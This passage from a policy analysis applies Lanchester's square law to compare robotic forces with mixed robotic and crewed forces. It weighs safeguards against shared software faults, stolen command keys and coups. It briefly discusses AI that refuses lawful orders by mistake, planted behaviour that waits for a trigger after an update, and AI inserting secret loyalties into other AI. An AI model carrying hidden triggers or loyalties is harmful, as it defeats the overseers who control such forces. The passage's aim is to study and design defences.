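3. Dividing one equation by the other gives *A* d*A* = *B* d*B*, which means that *A*² − *B*² stays constant throughout the fight.
4. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side therefore has √(larger² − smaller²) units.

If 1,000 units fight 500 enemy units, they win with 866 left. If another 500 enemy units then arrive, the 866 beat them too and finish with 707. If all 1,000 enemy units had come at once, the fight would have been a draw.

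When the weapons differ, a side's strength is the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A unit that costs three times as much therefore has to be nine times as effective to be worth its price.

The square law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy, shifts its fire as soon as it destroys a target, and stays equally effective to the end. It also assumes that nobody retreats, hides or runs out of ammunition. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, a linear law fits better, because extra men also give the enemy more to hit. Strength then grows with the number of units, not its square. One-way attack drones don't fit the square law well, since a drone that destroys one tank cannot attack the next.

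The best-known success of Lanchester's square law is its fit to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) found that the law explained 99.4% of the variation in American troop numbers. In the best fit, each Japanese defender caused about five times as many casualties a day as each American. But many other formulas also explained more than 99%, and even the linear law explained 90%. No daily record of Japanese losses exists, so the formulas had to match only the American numbers day by day. When Stymfal calculated the Americans' loss rate for each day separately, it varied widely and tended to fall, although the law assumes it is constant.

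Other battles fit worse. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the Inchon-Seoul campaign in Korea did not fit a single square-law battle. A series of three square-law battles did fit, but three battles with constant casualties fitted just as well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law fits the German offensive of 1944. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well, and that with the right coefficients they all gave about the same result. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on data the institute had compiled, none of which established the square law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) claims errors below 0.5% for German strength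 at Kursk, where the original law was off by 7% early in the battle. However, fitting a model to a battle whose result is known is easier than predicting a new one.

An assessor should therefore not use the law to forecast losses. It is more useful for comparing two forces under the same assumptions, especially when the answer depends only on which side is larger.

### The worked comparison

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. An enemy has 500 units. For the same money, a state can buy force A, with 1,000 machines, or force B, with 600 machines and 300 crewed units. A crewed unit costs a third more than a machine. All units on both sides fight equally well.

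| What happens | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 1,000 against 500: wins with 866 left | 900 against 500: wins with 748 left |
| One fault stops 60% of the machines | 400 against 500: loses | 540 against 500: wins with 204 left |
| The same 60% change sides | 400 against 1,100: loses | 540 against 860: loses |

On an ordinary day, both forces win, but force A finishes with 118 more units than force B and puts no crews at risk. Force B loses lives as well as 152 units. If the enemy hits crewed and uncrewed units at the same rate, about 51 of the lost units are crewed.

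Whether force B is the better choice depends on how likely the fault is and how bad a defeat would be. If only surviving units matter and a defeat counts as zero, force A has the better average until the chance of the fault exceeds 37%. Few governments would count only surviving units, and if the state considers a defeat as bad as losing a further 10,000 units, force B is better once the chance exceeds about 1.1%. For comparison, the beta-factor example gave a 26% chance of at least one total stoppage in 30 missions.

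Force B is one of many possible mixtures. If the state buys *c* crewed units, it can afford 1,000 − 4*c*/3 machines. After the fault, 40% of the machines still work, so the state has about 400 + 0.47*c* working units. This exceeds 500 once *c* reaches 215. With 215 crewed units and 713 machines, the force still wins an ordinary battle with 782 units left.

To survive the defection, the state needs 553 crewed units, enough to outnumber the original enemy and its own former machines combined. It can then afford only 262 machines, and it wins an ordinary battle with 644 units left.

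The defection is so much harder to survive because each machine the state loses also joins the enemy. Buying more machines would not help. Every ten extra machines leave the state with four more that work after either the fault or the defection, but the defection also gives the enemy six. An assessor who thinks more than half the machines could defect at once should therefore count each additional machine as a liability in a defection.

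Both thresholds, 215 and 553, hold under the linear law as well, since they require only that the larger of two equally armed sides wins. They are much more sensitive to other assumptions:

- **The share of machines affected.** Force A survives any fault that stops fewer than half its machines, and if the fault stops fewer than a quarter, it still has more working units than force B. It survives a defection only if fewer than a quarter of the machines change sides. Force B survives one if fewer than a third do.
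- **The price of a crewed unit.** If a crewed unit costs at least twice as much as a machine and fights no better, no affordable mixture survives the 60% fault, because even an all-crewed force would have no more than 500 units. An F-35 costs about three times the target price of the uncrewed jets meant to fly with it, though it can probably also do more than one of them.
- **The timing.** If the fault strikes after force A has reduced the enemy to 250, about 360 of its machines still work and it wins anyway. An enemy who can trigger the fault will do so at the start.

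Simulations of drone battles suggest that small changes in conditions can turn a win into a loss. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) modelled attackers flying towards a valuable target and defenders launched to intercept them, and varied the weapons' range and rate of fire. They found break points between success and failure that intuition or simple calculation often could not have predicted. They present these break points as properties of the model and leave others to check them against real drones.

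The choice of model can also change the answer. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), the attackers are 50 drones with longer-ranged weapons than the defenders. About 52 defenders are needed under one way of representing losses and about 65 under another. A cruder version, in which losses did not weaken the defenders' ability to herd the attackers, suggested substantially fewer than 50. A margin of 40 units is therefore too small to rely on. If beating an enemy of 500 likewise took 650 units, force B's remaining 540 would lose, and the state would need 536 crewed units instead of 215 to survive the fault.

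### What war games can add

The calculation assumes that both sides fight to the end, but a commander who has just lost 600 machines may retreat, ask an ally for help or threaten to escalate. A war game can explore such choices because people play each side and react to each other, and umpires decide the results of their moves.

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published a report on a game about a crisis in East Asia in which the forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines in order to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. This was one game with one set of players, so it shows that these things can happen but not how often.

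Repeating a game many times would help, and AI models can play repeatedly without getting tired. In 2024, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues compared such models with human players. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the researchers had language models simulate the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the humans but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. Newer models may do better, but a state should test that before using them to predict an enemy.

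*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a workshop in Washington where experts considered a notional attack by large numbers of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes. They regarded a nuclear explosion intended to destroy electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO. The workshop suggests that an army planning such an attack should expect electronic warfare before physical strikes, but nobody played the attacker, so it could not show how the attacker would respond.

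A wargame is useful for studying how commanders respond when most of their machines stop working. Several pairs of teams face the same crisis, half with force A and half with force B, and the umpires stop most of the machines on the third day without warning. Observers record who notices first, what orders the commanders give, and whether they use the crewed units in time. The game cannot show that a fault will stop 60% of the machines, because the umpires choose that number. It is also a poor way to measure how often a force would win. If eight teams play with force B and six win, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 97%.

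### Seven safeguards

No single safeguard covers all the ways of losing a machine force. An assessor can begin by checking which of the dangers each one addresses:

| Safeguard | A shared fault | An enemy with stolen access | A leader who misuses the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed units outside the network | Yes | Yes, if there are enough | Partly, since crews may refuse |
| Several suppliers | Only if the systems really differ | Partly | Hardly |
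| Manual drills | Yes, for crews with usable weapons | Yes, for the same crews | No |
| Limits on how many machines one order can reach | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Divided authority over keys and updates | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AI trained to refuse unlawful orders | No | Partly | Yes, if the training holds |
| Staged updates | Yes, if the update caused it | Partly | Partly |

**Crewed units outside the network** protect against the widest range of causes, including ones nobody has thought of. Keeping them means having fewer machines in peacetime and losing crew members in war, and crews can also desert. This reserve often fails because it still depends on the network. Force B needs at least 261 of its 300 crewed units to win after the fault, so it no longer wins if 40 of them get their orders or fuel through the system that has stopped.

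**Manual drills** make sure crews can still do the work. One working day a month takes about 5% of their training time. Kunertova advises NATO to keep "rehearsed secondary systems" for passing on information, rather than only making digital copies of all its procedures. Drills fail when staff know the date and prepare for it, or when the drills cover shooting but not planning, which people tend to forget faster.

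**Several suppliers** can be better value than crews if the danger is a fault in one model. Suppose maintaining a second, separate software family costs 10% of the budget, so the state has 900 machines, 450 of each type. A fault that stops 60% of one type leaves 630 machines, and the state wins with 383 left, compared with 204 for force B, without risking a crew. But if the fault is in something both types share and stops 60% of each, only 360 machines still work and the state loses. It therefore makes sense to buy a second family to protect against software faults in one type, and crewed units to protect against faults in anything the two families share.

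**Limits on how many machines one order can reach** protect mainly against theft and misuse. If each command key works on only 100 machines, an enemy who steals one key gains control of only 100. Force A then has 900 machines against 600 and wins with 671 left. Forethought similarly recommends that governments let no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Nobody knows exactly how many systems that would take, and a few hundred machines in the capital may matter more than thousands at the border.

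The limit can keep the force from concentrating, which is the source of its advantage under the square law. If ten groups of 100 machines attack the 500 enemies one after another, they lose all 1,000 machines and the enemy still has 387 units. Ten commanders who coordinate well can avoid this, but they need a communication channel, and the army must ensure that no one can use it to control all ten groups. The limit also fails if one person collects several keys, or if one software update reaches all ten groups.

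**Divided authority** means that no one person can use a command key or sign an update alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each official has a 1% chance of misusing such power and a 5% chance of being out of reach when the state needs a decision:

| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance that the state cannot act in time |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 1% | 5% |
| Two officials must both agree | 0.01% | 9.8% |
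| Any two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree is better on both counts than relying on one. But the calculation assumes that the officials are independent, which is not true of three people who owe their posts to the same president. The same rule would work poorly for stopping the machines, since a dangerous attack might continue while one official looks for another. Letting any one of the three stop them would be faster, but would create about a 3% chance that one of them switches off the force for an enemy's benefit.

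**AI trained to refuse unlawful orders** would restore part of the check that soldiers provide. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", which are AI agents designed to obey core laws even when the people they work for tell them otherwise. They worried, among other things, that a government could use agents without this constraint as perfectly obedient henchmen. Forethought wants developers to adopt a similar rule, and adds that AI used to build other AI should refuse to insert secret loyalties.

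This safeguard requires software that can understand the order and its purpose. A drone's recognition model can tell a truck from a tank, but it can't tell whether it is being used in a lawful war or a coup, so the software that plans missions and passes on commands has to be what refuses. A president can mislead even capable software by falsely reporting an armed uprising, or might change the law first. An AI that carries out any legal instruction may also help with steps that are each lawful but later make a coup possible, as happens in one of Forethought's scenarios. If all the copies run the same model, a deception that works on one works on the rest.

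**Staged updates** limit the damage from a bad version. The army installs each new version on a tenth of the machines, watches them for two weeks, and only then updates the rest. If the update contains the fault in the example, force A loses 60 machines instead of 600. The drawback is that most of the force uses older software during those two weeks. Staging also doesn't protect against faults that appear after the two weeks, or against planted behaviour that waits for a date or signal after every machine has the new version.

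### Where the safeguards conflict

A model that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones too, and if unlawful orders are rare, most of its refusals may be mistakes. Suppose it refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones, and one order in 10,000 is unlawful. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and at most one unlawful one. About 99% of its refusals would be wrong, so officers would soon learn to override them without thinking.

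The army could train the model to refuse only a short list of orders, such as arresting members of parliament. That would reduce the false alarms, but plotters could plan around the list. The army could also send each refusal to a duty lawyer who does not answer to the officer who gave the order. But the lawyer would need time to review each refusal, and an enemy who learned what triggers them could provoke dozens during an attack. Suppliers may also hesitate to build a model that can refuse orders, because the appeals court in the Anthropic case accepted the possibility of refusals as a reason to exclude a company.

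Divided authority slows a defence in the same way. ARI, an American group that campaigns for rules on AI, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. A drone flying at 500 km/h covers almost 700 metres in that time. One operator who spends five seconds on each target can approve only 12 a minute, so 60 targets a minute would require five operators. ARI would exempt defensive systems that have to react at once, and would let commanders waive the rule. These exceptions are sensible, but in a hard war commanders might waive the rule so often that it no longer has any effect.

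Kunertova recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and delegate authority beforehand for situations with too little time to consult. Delegation allows a fast defence, but it removes the need for a second signature in an emergency, and plotters usually claim there is an emergency. The state can reduce this risk by delegating authority over defensive weapons only, in a fixed area and for a few hours at a time. Software updates are seldom as urgent, so there is little reason to let anyone sign them alone.

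Staged updates also conflict with quickly replacing a captured model. In the earlier example, the army replaced its model every four weeks and the enemy needed three weeks to field a decoy, so the decoy worked for one week in four and the force lost 12.5% of its hits. If a tenth of the force tries each version for two weeks first, the enemy can capture it from them on the first day and need only one more week once the rest of the force installs it. The decoy then works against the rest for three weeks in four, and they lose 37.5% of their hits.

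The army can avoid most of this loss by trying new versions behind the front, where the enemy is unlikely to capture one. A trial there is less realistic and may miss a fault that appears only under jamming. For an urgent correction, it may be better to shorten the trial to two or three days and accept some risk.

### What if a rival accepts the risk?

Supporters of rapid automation can use the square law to argue against these safeguards. If a rival with the same budget buys 1,000 machines and accepts the risk of a shared fault, it beats force B's 900 units and has 436 machines left, provided everything works. Supporters can add that a more reliable force is no benefit to a state that loses the war. According to ARI, two successive American administrations have in effect judged that adopting AI slowly is worse than adopting it before settling the questions of safety and oversight.

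The objection still holds if the state must rely on the rival being unlucky. Force B wins with 806 left if a fault stops 60% of the rival's machines, but it loses on any day without a fault, so it is the favourite only if a fault is more likely than not. The state has a much better answer if it can cause the fault itself, for instance by using a flaw that its engineers have found in captured drones. Spending money on finding such flaws may then do more good than spending it on matching the rival's numbers.

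A state can also pay for both safety and numbers. A mixed force of 667 machines and 333 crewed units is as large as the rival's and costs 11% more. A state somewhat richer than its rival can afford this, but a poorer one that already struggles to keep up cannot.

Numbers may also matter less in contests other than battles between equal budgets. Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, studied campaigns including the Battle of Britain and the air war over the Falklands, and argue that air defenders can be effective without large numbers if they deter many attackers. In a crisis short of war, numbers may matter even less. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that autonomous weapons widen the gap between a strong state and a weak one but change little between equals, who still have to put their own people at risk to make a threat believable.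 If that is right, crewed units have a value in a crisis that no number of machines can replace. The argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with the RAND researchers' conclusions about deterrence.

The rival's lead may also be smaller than it looks, as the missile gap was. In one of Kunertova's future scenarios, countries race for "phantom AI advantages" because their leaders overestimate AI's near-term benefits.

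If both states accept the risk, each has 1,000 machines and neither is ahead. The first shared fault may then decide the war, and a side that knows of a flaw in the other's software has a reason to strike before the other fixes it. Both would be safer with more reliable forces. Black calls efforts to reduce the risks of international competition over AI essential to strategic stability, but an agreement on safeguards would be hard to check, because satellite images can show how many crewed brigades a state has but not who signs its software updates.

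A state has the least reason to copy its rival on safeguards that take few machines out of the force. Dividing the signing keys, staging routine updates and practising without the network take mostly staff time, so a state can adopt them whatever its rival does. A second software family and a crewed reserve are expensive, and a poorer state may reasonably decide that it can afford only one of them. It should not delay that decision for long. ARI points out that weapons programmes gain supporters once the buying starts and that armies come to depend on what they have, which makes limits harder to impose later.
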